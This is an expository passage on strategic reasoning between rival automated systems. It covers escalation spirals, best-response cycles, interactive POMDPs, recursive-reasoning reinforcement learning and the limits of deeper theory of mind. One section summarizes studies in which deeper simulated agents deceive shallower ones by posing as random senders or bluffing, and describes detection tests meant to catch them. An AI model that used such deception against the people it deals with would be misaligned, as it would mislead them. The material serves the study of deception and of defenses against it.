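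The same product determines how much suspicion magnifies a disturbance. Suppose each side raises its own probability of mistaken attack by half a point for every point of increase it sees in the other's. If an outside cause such as a software fault then raises A's probability by one point, mutual adjustment brings the total rise to 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 points, for A and 0.67 points for B. If each side instead matches nine-tenths of the other's rise, the same fault adds 5.3 points for A and 4.7 for B. If each side matches the other's rise in full, both probabilities keep climbing until war is certain.

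Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this model to Schelling's early career as a Keynesian economist, when Schelling used the same kind of mutual adjustment to study national income and total spending. Wilson points out that each side in the model treats the other's probability as constant, although it keeps changing. So the spiral comes from reacting without anticipating, not from especially deep reasoning. But anticipation doesn't necessarily remove the danger. When Schelling had each side choose its setting once, knowing the other's options but not its choice, the stable point of the adjustment process was still an equilibrium.

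Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyze a spiral between players who do reason fully but don't know each other's costs of aggression. If everyone with a cost below some cutoff c attacks, the players who then prefer to attack are those with costs below

μ + F(c)(d − μ)

where F(c) is the share of players with costs below c, μ is the gain from catching a peaceful opponent, and d is the loss from being caught. In the example with μ = 1, d = 10 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 9, this works out to 1 + c. The slope is exactly 1, so nothing stops the cutoff from climbing until everybody attacks.

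If low costs are rarer, with F(c) = (c/9)², the cutoff rises from 1 to 1.11, then to 1.14, and stops just below 1.15. The share of players who attack rises only from 1.2% to 1.6%. Universal attack is still an equilibrium, since a player certain of being attacked does better by attacking too, but a few committed aggressors no longer force the others into it. The outcome differs because fewer players have costs just above the cutoff, where a small increase in attacks would lead them to attack too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that attacking spreads to everyone, however few committed aggressors there are, if F(c)d is at least as large as c at every cost level.

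Costless talk can stop fear from spreading between players. In one equilibrium, the most aggressive players and the peaceful majority send a friendly message, while moderately aggressive players send a hostile one. These moderates care most about knowing what the opponent will do, and a hostile message removes the doubt, even if it often leads to an arms race. Two players who exchange friendly messages therefore know that neither is a moderate, so fear cannot spread through the moderates from the most aggressive players to the peaceful ones. Public knowledge of even one side's true costs can also prevent the spread, because the fear has to be mutual.

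### People who chase each other in circles

Researchers disagree about whether anticipation should calm such dynamics or sustain them. Reinhard Selten proved that, in a large class of games with mixed equilibria, adding anticipation to sufficiently slow learning makes the equilibria locally stable. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) found that people's anticipation seemed to sustain a cycle.

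In one experiment, 123 psychology students played the Mod Game, a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, in 22 groups of 2 to 10. In each of 200 rounds, everyone chose a number from 1 to 24 and earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one lower. The numbers were arranged in a circle, so that 1 beat 24. (Some groups played with the direction reversed.) In equilibrium, everyone picks at random. The students instead bunched together and moved around the circle, advancing by an average of 4.7 numbers per round. This advance grew by about 1.7 numbers over the 200 rounds. They also earned more than random players would have, which was possible because one player's point didn't reduce anyone else's score.

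Frey and Goldstone equate each step of reasoning with an advance of two numbers, which makes the average depth 2.35 steps. This estimate is within the usual range for people, but it assumes that a player who takes no steps repeats the previous choice. The students had six seconds per decision and earned an average bonus of $1.33, so weak incentives may have influenced their choices. Two groups' choices looked almost random, and another group accelerated until it was cycling backward.

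Their follow-up, *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics* (2015), tested whether the pattern depended on the circle. In the Runway Game, players again score by choosing a number one higher than another player's, but the numbers have no upper limit. Groups climbed together, typically by about three numbers at a time. Adding an option that gave the game an equilibrium made little difference, because players deliberately chose it in fewer than 1% of rounds. Depth of reasoning varied between groups but became more uniform within them, so Frey and Goldstone suggest that this depth was a group norm rather than a limit on anyone's ability.

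They concede that the players may not have been doing much reasoning. Some groups advanced as if thinking ten steps ahead, and large hops took no longer to choose than small ones. A habit of adding a fixed number to the last choice would produce the same behavior. The clustering was also weaker in zero-sum versions, where a player could gain a point only if another lost one, and there was no evidence of a shared depth of reasoning in the zero-sum Mod Game. Military rivals may therefore be less likely to fall into such a pattern than these students were.

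A cycle can be hard to notice in summary statistics. When pooled over all rounds, the choices in the 2013 experiment were hard to distinguish from random play, and the pattern appeared only in their order. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* describes persistent cycling in populations of players, even in versions of the game whose equilibrium is evolutionarily stable in theory. An analyst who counted only how often each drone system had pressed might see an equilibrium and miss a sequence that an opponent could exploit.

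### How common cycles are

In some games, the best responses form a loop. For example, a smuggler and a patrol boat each choose one of two channels. The patrol wants to be in the same channel as the smuggler, while the smuggler wants to avoid the patrol. The smuggler moves, the patrol follows, the smuggler moves back, and no pair of fixed choices satisfies both.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, measured how common such loops are by filling payoff tables with random numbers. They assumed that the players take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last move. By their formula, one game in eight contains a loop when the players' payoffs are uncorrelated and each player has two actions. With thirty actions each, 84% of games contain a loop and 36% have no pure equilibrium. Loops are more common when one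 player's gain tends to be the other's loss. With ten actions each and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games contain a loop.

Pangallo and colleagues then ran six more realistic learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions each, starting from 100 points in each game. One was a level-2 rule, in which each player predicts how the opponent is about to change its strategy and responds to that. For every rule, including level-2, the relative size of a game's loops predicted well how often learning failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75. When play failed to settle, it was usually chaotic rather than following the loop. They note that this chaos often makes it hard for even a rational player to forecast an opponent with statistics.

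Games with random payoffs may be a poor guide to real conflicts. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that if real games seldom contain best-response cycles, the reason needs explaining. One possible reason is that players share interests. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects formulas that show how much this matters. With ten actions each, a random game in which both players receive the same payoff has about five pure equilibria on average and no best-response cycles. A random game with unrelated payoffs has one pure equilibrium on average, and only about one in 9,000 random zero-sum games has any.

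Even a small amount of common interest may be enough for iterated reasoning to settle. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for large random games in which the players' payoffs are identical in some share of outcomes and unrelated in the rest. However small that share, best responses almost always reach a pure equilibrium. Nuclear rivals both want to avoid mutual destruction, so their game is not purely zero-sum. But their agreement is concentrated in a few terrible outcomes rather than scattered at random, so we can't infer from the theorem whether a particular rivalry will settle.

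### Stable and safe

Even if the rivalry settled, it could still be unsafe. In the alert-level example, m determines whether the levels converge, but the point they converge to also depends on c. With 10 + 0.5x the levels settle at 20, and with 40 + 0.5x they settle at 80, at the same rate. A test that checked only for convergence would pass both systems.

Schelling's warning systems can settle at a similarly bad outcome. Each side has set its alarm as well as it can given the other's setting, yet both would be better off with less sensitive alarms. If the two sides are equally likely to attack on purpose and must use identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning system at all. Such agreements are hard to enforce because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long its operators will wait to be sure in an emergency, and the other side can't inspect that in advance. An alarm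 threshold stored in software would raise much the same problem.

Schelling therefore looked at changes the other side could observe, including some that seem to weaken the side making them. With h = 0.5 in his payoffs, suppose B has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and A has none. If A waits, it expects 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it attacks, it expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, leaving both with 0. Now suppose A's forces are visibly incapable of surprise, so that attacking is worth nothing even against an opponent who waits. A then prefers to wait, B has no reason to strike first, and A expects 0.1 instead of 0. By this reasoning, A should be willing to reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even to pay for a better alarm on B's side. Schelling compares the rivals to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault,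 where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

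## Nested beliefs in sequential decisions and the limits of extra depth

In the calculations so far, each system knew the payoffs and only had to predict the opponent's choice. In the strait, A would also have radar returns that might be drones or fishing boats, and B would have different returns. A would have to judge what is out there, what B has probably seen and what B now believes, and revise all three judgments every time the sensors refresh.

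A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes a single agent that acts step by step in a world it can't fully see. The agent's *belief* is a probability for each possible state of the world. The agent updates its belief after each action and observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward from there on. The belief sums up everything the agent has seen, so the agent doesn't need to store its history. But a POMDP can include another agent only as noise, a fixed chance that the world changes by itself, which describes B poorly because B learns.

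*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) defines an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which each state combines a physical condition of the world with a model of the other agent. The model can be crude, such as "B acts at random", or it can fully describe a rational agent, with its beliefs, possible actions, sensors and preferences. A's belief assigns probabilities to combinations such as "there is a submarine in the strait, and B is 80% sure of it".

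Neither agent can directly observe or change the other's model. A can influence B's beliefs only by changing something B can observe, and this also applies when A makes a deterrent threat.

### One belief update in numbers

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game about a tiger. Agents A and B face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. On each turn, an agent can open a door or listen. It gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. It may also hear a creak if the other agent has opened a door. Opening a door makes the tiger's position random again.

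Suppose A thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and knows that B thinks so too. The update has two steps. In the *prediction* step, A works out what B will do and what B may learn from it. Listening is the best action at a 50% belief, so A expects B to listen and become 85% sure of one side or the other. The probability that the tiger is on the left and B hears it there is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

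In the *correction* step, A uses its own observation. It hears a growl from the left and no creak. It multiplies the cases with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The silence is equally likely in all four cases, so it has no effect.)

| Tiger | B's belief | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% sure of left | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
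| Left | 85% sure of right | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 85% sure of left | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 85% sure of right | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

A is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 74.5% sure that B thinks so too. If A listens again and hears another growl from the left, it becomes 97% sure. It then gives a 70% chance that B is equally sure, a 26% chance that B has heard one growl from each side and is back at 50%, and a 4% chance that B is 97% sure that the tiger is on the right. On the last turn, an agent opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure. A should therefore expect B to open the right-hand door with 70% probability, listen with 26% and open the left-hand door with 4%.

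If A treated B as noise, it would make the same forecast of B's action on every turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this approach with an I-POMDP agent, which models B, in a three-turn game where A starts with no information about B's beliefs. With two turns left, after hearing a growl and no creak, the I-POMDP agent assigns a 96.6% probability to B listening, while the agent that treats B as noise still assigns 80%. Modeling B makes no difference in a one-turn game, and its advantage is larger with three turns than with two.

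### Why the nesting stops, and what it costs

The example covers what B believes about the tiger, but B may also have beliefs about A, including about A's beliefs about B. With unlimited nesting, a program can approach the correct update but never finish computing it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 agents, as A does in the example, and each higher level adds beliefs about agents at the level below.

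This cutoff has the same weakness as the one in level-k models: an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Raising the limit doesn't remove the problem. To be optimal against every opponent, an agent would have to model opponents that are modeling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such an agent to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

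If an agent considers M possible models at each level, solving an I-POMDP of depth l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, each of which can be very hard. With ten models per level, that is about 100 problems at depth 2 and 100,000 at depth 5, so a computer a hundred times faster could go only two levels deeper. Most of the computation comes from uncertainty about what kind of opponent the agent faces. If A were certain of B's model at every level, M would be 1 and each level would add just one problem, which is why level-k calculations need so little computation.

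*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) describes an agent that keeps and updates a limited number of sampled beliefs at each level. Sampling reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of plans the agent has to compare.

### Learning to anticipate a response

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents improve by trial and error in a shared environment. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in this field developed methods that replace nested beliefs and require less computation. With these methods, an agent learns to predict an opponent's actions directly, without tracking everything the opponent might believe.

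Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as PR2. Ordinary opponent models predict the other agent's action from the situation. PR2 predicts it from the situation and the agent's own action, so that the agent can ask how the opponent would react to each thing it might do:

π(a, b | s) = π_A(a | s) × ρ_B(b | s, a)

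Here s is the situation, a and b are the two agents' actions, π_A is A's own strategy, and ρ_B is A's learned forecast of B's response. In the motivating example, A picks a number x and B picks y, and A receives xy while B receives −xy. If each agent keeps adjusting its number to increase its own payoff against the other's current number, the two circle around the equilibrium at zero and never reach it. PR2 stops after one level of recursion. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that people reason only one or two levels deep on average, and that simulations had found little benefit beyond two levels.

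In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) extended the method to any number of levels. GR2, their extended method, has a level-k version and a version with a Poisson mixture of lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy. They limited the computation by having every level below the top return a single action instead of a range of possible ones, and by sharing one neural network's parameters across the levels.

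GR2 was tested on the guessing game, where agents trained together for many rounds. With two agents and a multiplier of 0.7, GR2 reached the equilibrium guess of 0 at all three depths tested. PR2 reached 4.4, and five other methods ended between 7.1 and 18.6. Extra depth mattered more with ten agents and a multiplier of 1.1, where the equilibrium is 100. GR2 reached 92.2, 94.2 and 99.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. These figures measure how close agents come to equilibrium against copies of themselves, not how well they do against different opponents.

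Higher-level strategies can do worse than lower ones against some opponents, although the GR2 paper states that they weakly dominate lower ones, which would mean they never do worse. In the standoff game, a level-2 system loses 10 against another level-2 system, while a level-1 system in its place would lose only 1. The training procedure encourages a level-k strategy to do better than the level-(k − 2) strategy only against an opponent at level k − 1, which is a narrower condition than weak dominance.

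In *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Isele and colleagues (2022) give each agent an extra network that learns its best response to any actions by the others. Each network sends its chosen action to the rest, and one complete exchange adds one level of reasoning. The networks exchange only single actions, so computation grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. In a version of the xy game with numbers between −1 and 1, three older methods swung between the extremes, while the graph method settled at zero. PR2 behaved chaotically, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its assumption that all agents share the same goal. Anticipating one response can therefore stop a cycle, as Selten's theorem about slow learners suggested.

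But agents that anticipate in this way treat their own move as if the opponent could see it and react. In the surprise-attack game, such an agent expects the opponent to match its move, so striking would yield −5 and waiting 0. Both sides therefore wait. In the standoff game, it expects the opponent to make the opposite move, so pressing would yield 1 and holding −1. Both sides therefore press, and they collide. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a related failure in cooperative games with two equally good solutions, where each agent may settle on a different one. They consider exact ties rare, but the standoff game goes wrong without a tie, because each side prefers a different equilibrium.

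More recent work has returned to explicit beliefs. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps its own view of the world separate from what it thinks the other agent believes. It plans by searching a tree that alternates between the two agents' possible actions and observations, cutting off unlikely branches to limit computation. In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a nine-square grid. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest path, met in the center and stayed stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it expected the other in the center and went around. Only one agent at a time had theory of mind, so the test doesn't show what happens when each agent models the other.

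Researchers also still disagree about what artificial theory of mind should be. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) see a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of it. They suggest that engineers could learn from human biases, which save computation when people predict what others will believe and do.

### Tests of whether depth pays

PR2's designers relied on simulations from the University of Groningen. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) made agents with different orders of theory of mind play each other repeatedly in four competitive games. A zero-order agent predicts an opponent from its past behavior alone. A first-order agent also considers what it would do in the opponent's position, and a second-order agent considers that the opponent may be doing the same. First-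 and second-order agents clearly beat lower-order opponents, but going from second to third order helped much less.

The same pattern appeared in all four games, so the small number of actions in rock-paper-scissors can't fully explain the limits of extra depth. In that game, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so three steps of best responses lead back to the starting action. To check whether this short loop was the reason, De Weerd and colleagues included a version with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other, in which the loop takes five steps. The fourth game was a bidding contest that required planning over five rounds.

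*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found something similar when the agents could also gain by cooperating. First-order theory of mind helped agents offer better trades, and second-order agents did better still because they took competing offers into account. Orders beyond the second brought diminishing returns.

The benefit also depends on how much the situation changes. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, used a trading game in which players need colored chips to cross a board. Two players each make an offer to a third, who can accept at most one, so each proposer has to predict what its competitor will offer. In one example, the first player's offer would raise the third player's score from −5 to 55, while the rival offer would raise it only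 to 50.

Agents gained little from theory of mind when the board, chips and goals were the same in every game, because they could learn from experience which offers succeeded. When all three changed from game to game, agents could learn little from past offers, and those that reasoned about the others' goals scored higher. A crisis is more like the changing games, since rivals seldom face the same crisis twice.

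The Groningen group ultimately wanted to explain why humans evolved higher-order theory of mind when other animals apparently did not. One theory is that it evolved because it helped individuals compete socially. The 2013 results fit that theory up to second order. Beyond second order, even a modest increase in mental effort could cancel the gain, which may help explain why people don't reason more deeply. The 2022 results point to changing environments as another possible cause. These simulations compared agents whose order was fixed in advance, so they show which orders evolution might favor but don't show those orders evolving.

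Ma and colleagues compared depths 0, 1 and 2 of their own method. In a cooperative navigation task, depth 1 did slightly better than depth 0, which did slightly better than depth 2. In three competitive games, depths 0 and 1 generally did better than depth 2, but no depth was best throughout. They suggest that depth 2 did not help partly because each level draws its actions at random from a learned strategy, so each added level makes the forecast more random. They also suggest that repeated training already provides some of the depth, because the agents keep adapting to each other's latest strategies.

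A coarse model of another agent's beliefs can also cancel the benefit of an extra level. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to represent another agent's belief by a handful of samples from it. They explain the danger with another tiger game, in which B can hear that the tiger growled, but not from which side, and wants to know whether A is now certain where it is. If B represents A's belief by one sample, that sample is "left" half the time whether A is certain or guessing, so B cannot tell the two cases apart. Ten samples all agree if A is certain, but only about once in 500 times if A is guessing.

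The same effect appeared in a more complex version of rock-paper-scissors, in which players move around a map collecting items. With ten samples, agents that modeled their opponent's beliefs earned more than agents that modeled only the state of the game. With one sample, they did no better and perhaps slightly worse.

### Where the ceiling comes from

How much extra depth helps depends partly on the structure of the game. In the surprise-attack and standoff games, higher levels only repeat the choices of lower ones. Games with more actions leave more room for higher levels to choose differently, although third-order reasoning didn't help much in the five-action game either.

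The computation needed for deeper reasoning can't explain the test results, because the third-order agents in Groningen and the depth-2 agents of Ma and colleagues had already done the extra reasoning. It does matter for what designers can practically build. In Moreno and colleagues' method, computation grows as (nK)^l for n agents, K samples and l levels, and they too expect strongly diminishing returns from extra depth.

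Noise is a more likely cause. Suppose each layer of a forecast has an independent 15% chance of coming out backwards, and an error at one layer reverses the next, as it does in the standoff game. The final forecast is right 85% of the time with one layer, 67% with three and 58% with five, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Faster computers can reduce the part of this error that comes from taking too few samples, but not the part that comes from evidence about the opponent that the sensors never collected.

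The value of extra depth also depends on the opponents. In all four of the 2013 games, a player can guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random, and no depth of reasoning can beat a player who does. Against opponents that stop at level 1, the useful depth is 2, and an agent that misjudges where they stop can lose by reasoning further. Designers who expect shallow opponents will build shallow agents, which gives other designers little reason to build deeper ones. The limit set by opponents' depth could rise quickly if one side deployed a deeper reasoner and the others noticed.

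Faster machines would therefore benefit most from better information about the opponent. The learning methods rely on a great deal of it. Ma and colleagues' training procedure has access to every agent's strategy, and Moreno and colleagues give their agents the others' full histories once a game is over. A military rival would provide neither, so a developer can instead train a system against copies of itself. More computing power would let the system model those copies in greater depth, but its forecasts would be accurate only to the extent that the rival's system resembled the developer's.

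## What happens when an agent misjudges its opponent's depth

Suppose a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Level-1 then plays paper, level-2 plays scissors, and level-3 plays rock again. A level-2 player beats a level-1 opponent, but a level-3 player, who reasons one step further, loses to that opponent because paper beats rock. This is *overthinking*, reasoning so much deeper than the opponent that the payoff falls.

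Thinking too little can also lose, since a level-1 player's paper loses to a level-2 opponent's scissors. But the two risks aren't always equal. Suppose a player knows that its opponent is at level 1 or level 2, and let p be the chance of level 1. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, scissors, the level-2 move, is worth p on average, since it beats level 1 and ties with level 2. Rock, the level-3 move, beats level 2 but loses to level 1, so it is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Rock is better only if p is below one-third, so the player should reason at level 3 only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the opponent is at level 2.

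### How a deeper opponent deceives a shallower one

A deeper opponent can influence a shallow agent's beliefs as well as predict its behavior. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used the I-POMDP framework to simulate a market between two agents with nested beliefs. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange, and each step lowers its payoff by 1. A seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

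Depth numbering starts at −1, for a buyer that ignores the seller. A depth-0 seller models that buyer, a depth-1 buyer models that seller, and so on. Suppose an apple is 2 steps away and worth 1 to the buyer, and an orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. A depth −1 buyer walks to the orange and gains 1. The depth-0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges just under 8 for it, so the buyer gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2.

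A depth-1 buyer foresees this and takes the nearby apple, at a loss of 1. The seller now thinks the apple could be worth anything from 2 to 10 and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer then buys the orange it preferred, gains 4, and ends with 3. These figures leave out the randomness that the model adds to the buyer's choices. The buyer only maximizes its own reward, and nobody programmed it to deceive. Alon and colleagues stress that modeling another mind leads to deception here only because the two sides' interests conflict.

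A depth-2 seller expects the trick, so it ignores the choice of a nearby fruit but still treats a long walk as good evidence of the buyer's preference. A depth-3 buyer can then manage only minor deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. One step of depth therefore produces deception and the next produces skepticism, but further steps gain little, much as the Groningen group found in its competitive games.

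Deception can last longer in a repeated game. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents playing 12 rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The simplest senders are either random or threshold senders. A random sender makes random offers regardless of how the receiver responds. A threshold sender starts by offering nothing, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, and insists on keeping some minimum. A depth-0 receiver tries to work out which kind it faces. If it thinks it faces a threshold sender, it refuses low offers to get better ones. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve later offers, so in that case it accepts any offer that meets its own minimum.

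A depth-1 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would rarely do, and then keeps making the lowest offer the receiver will accept. The receiver doesn't detect the deception, because a random sender is as likely to produce twelve identical offers as any other particular sequence. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game in which the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than its victim expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

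### Suspicion of simple opponents

A depth-2 receiver recognizes this pretense and does better against the deceiver, but it does worse against simple senders. In the paranoia simulations, it took an average of five rounds to identify a truly random sender, while the depth-0 receiver took two. It needed more evidence because its model allowed for a schemer that might behave the same way.

The depth-2 receiver's more damaging mistake came against threshold senders. Its model contains only random senders and depth-1 senders who might pose as random. A run of very low offers doesn't look like a depth-1 sender's strategy, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts most offers. Because a threshold sender raises its offer only after a refusal, the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake, and it earns little from an opponent that a depth-0 receiver handles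 easily.

Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia in people, but they only propose experiments to test this. Being slow to recognize random senders resembles excess suspicion. The second failure is closer to resignation, because the receiver ends up blaming chance rather than a plot.

The depth-2 receiver suspected a purpose behind odd behavior only when it expected its opponent to act precisely. When the researchers made every agent's choices much more erratic, the receiver mistook random offers for the clumsy play of a harmless sender. By that logic, a drone system that assumes its rival executes plans exactly would be more likely to mistake a navigation fault for a feint.

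These receivers fail partly because each assumes that any sender able to reason at all reasons exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues suggest having agents assume a mixture of depths instead, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, or letting an agent lower its own depth once its partner proves harmless. Assuming a mixture would take more computation.

### Noticing that no model fits

A shallow agent can't represent a deeper one, but it can notice when its opponent's behavior doesn't match any opponent it can model. Alon and colleagues built this idea into an agent they call aleph-IPOMDP. It keeps its usual nested beliefs and applies two additional tests to each type of opponent it can model.

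One test asks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. The agent simulates many sequences of actions that the type might have produced and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It compresses the real sequence too and checks whether the result falls within the usual range. This catches the fake random sender, because twelve identical offers compress far better than nearly all random sequences do. (When actions don't depend on what came before, the agent can simply compare how often each action occurs with how often it should.)

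The other test compares the agent's total reward with what it would probably have earned against that type. A type that fails either test stays excluded for the rest of the game. Once the agent has excluded every type, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a *grim trigger*, in which the receiver refuses every offer from then on and both sides get nothing.

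The sender in these simulations could predict both tests. It still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn about as much as it would from a random sender. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The outcome was fairer but not always better for the receiver, which averaged between almost nothing and almost half a unit per round, depending on the settings and the sender. Against the less demanding sender, the receiver earned less than half as much under some settings as it had while being deceived. The more demanding sender, which aimed to keep at least half, played only when the tests were lenient. Alon and colleagues count its withdrawal as successful deterrence, but the receiver also earns nothing when the sender withdraws.

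The zero-sum test gave a clearer result. Chance picks one of two games, and the row player may learn which. The column player never learns which, and neither player sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. Each payoff is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
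| **Game 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a simple row player who knows which game is being played chooses top. A depth-0 column player infers the game from this and chooses middle, so both get 0. A depth-1 row player bluffs by starting with bottom, as if this were game 2. The depth-0 column player believes the bluff, chooses left, and loses 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points. A depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses right, so the bluffer loses 2 each time.

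With the aleph tests, the bluffer detects that no depth-0 opponent would play this way. The payoffs are hidden, so it can't use the reward test and relies on the typicality test alone. It then switches to *minimax* play, choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. In game 1 that action is the top row, which can't yield less than 0. The deeper player's best reply is the middle column, and both end up with 0.

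### Deterring a cleverer opponent

In both tests, the shallower agent never understands what its opponent is doing. It protects itself with a punishment that the opponent can foresee. A deeper opponent foresees this punishment especially well because it can simulate the shallower agent completely. The threat would not deter an opponent too simple to predict it.

Refusing every offer also hurts the receiver, so a receiver that could reconsider would soon start accepting again, and its threat would lack credibility by Zagare's standard. The threat works in the simulation because the program carries it out automatically. Between real rivals, the shallower side would want its opponent to know that a trigger exists, because otherwise the opponent may set it off by accident. But it would want to hide the exact threshold, since an opponent that knows it can deceive right up to it, as the senders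 did.

False alarms are a serious drawback of this kind of defense. In the ultimatum game, strict settings made the receiver treat truly random senders as impostors and give up money it could have had. The risk also builds up over time, because an excluded type is never reconsidered. If the system in the strait ran a test every second and condemned an innocent opponent once in a million tests, it would raise a false alarm about every twelve days.

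As designed, the reward test also flags an opponent that is more generous than expected, so an agent might see a rival's unexpected restraint as a trap. A designer could switch off this part of the test. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, which would let an agent respond mildly to weak evidence. In their simulations, no settings were best against every sender.

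### Messages that never settle the matter

Deep reasoning can also harm two agents that want the same thing. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) introduced a puzzle in which two allied generals must decide separately whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. With the payoffs from Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014), a general who holds back always gets 0. If the enemy is weak, each general gets 1 from a joint attack, but a general who attacks alone gets −2. If the enemy is strong, any general who attacks gets −2.

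Only General 1 learns the enemy's strength. If the enemy is weak, General 1's computer automatically emails General 2's, which confirms receipt, and the first computer confirms the confirmation. This continues until a message gets lost. If each message has a 1% chance of being lost, the computers send about 100 messages on average. Both generals then know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. Yet if both are fully rational and believe each other to be, they never attack.

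If General 2 has received nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so General 2 holds. Suppose General 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back. There is a 50.3% chance that the message was lost and a 49.7% chance that the reply was. If the message was lost, General 2 is holding. Even if General 2 would attack when only the reply was lost, attacking is worth 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2 = −0.51 to General 1, so General 1 holds. General 2, after receiving one message and no answer to the reply, faces the same odds about General 1 and also holds. The same argument applies to every later message, so no finite number of confirmations is enough to make either general attack.

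Rubinstein doubted that real generals would behave this way, since people don't reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki shows that generals with limited depth can coordinate an attack, but only if they have the right beliefs about each other's depth. Suppose that level-0 generals always attack. Once a general knows that the enemy is weak, attacking is the better choice if the other general is more than two-thirds likely to attack. In a level-k model, each general expects an opponent exactly one level lower, and the number of messages a general needs before attacking grows with the general's level. A level-20 general needs more than ten messages, and no number is enough for every level.

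In the cognitive hierarchy with t = 1.5, the requirement stops growing almost at once. Suppose General 2 has received one message. There is about a 50% chance that the reply got lost and General 1 has no confirmation. In that case, a General 1 at level 1 or 2 would still attack, because they think it likely enough that their partner is at level 0 and attacks regardless. Only those at level 3 or above would hold, and they make up 19% of the population, so General 2 puts the chance that General 1 holds at 10% or less, and attacks. The same reasoning leads General 1 to attack after one confirmation, so every general who has received a message attacks, whatever their level.

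More generally, Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is enough for everyone if high-level players assign less than about two-thirds probability to the levels just below their own. The result holds even if just under a third of the players can reason without limit, provided they know how rare they are. A general who becomes better at reasoning but keeps the same beliefs about others will act the same way.

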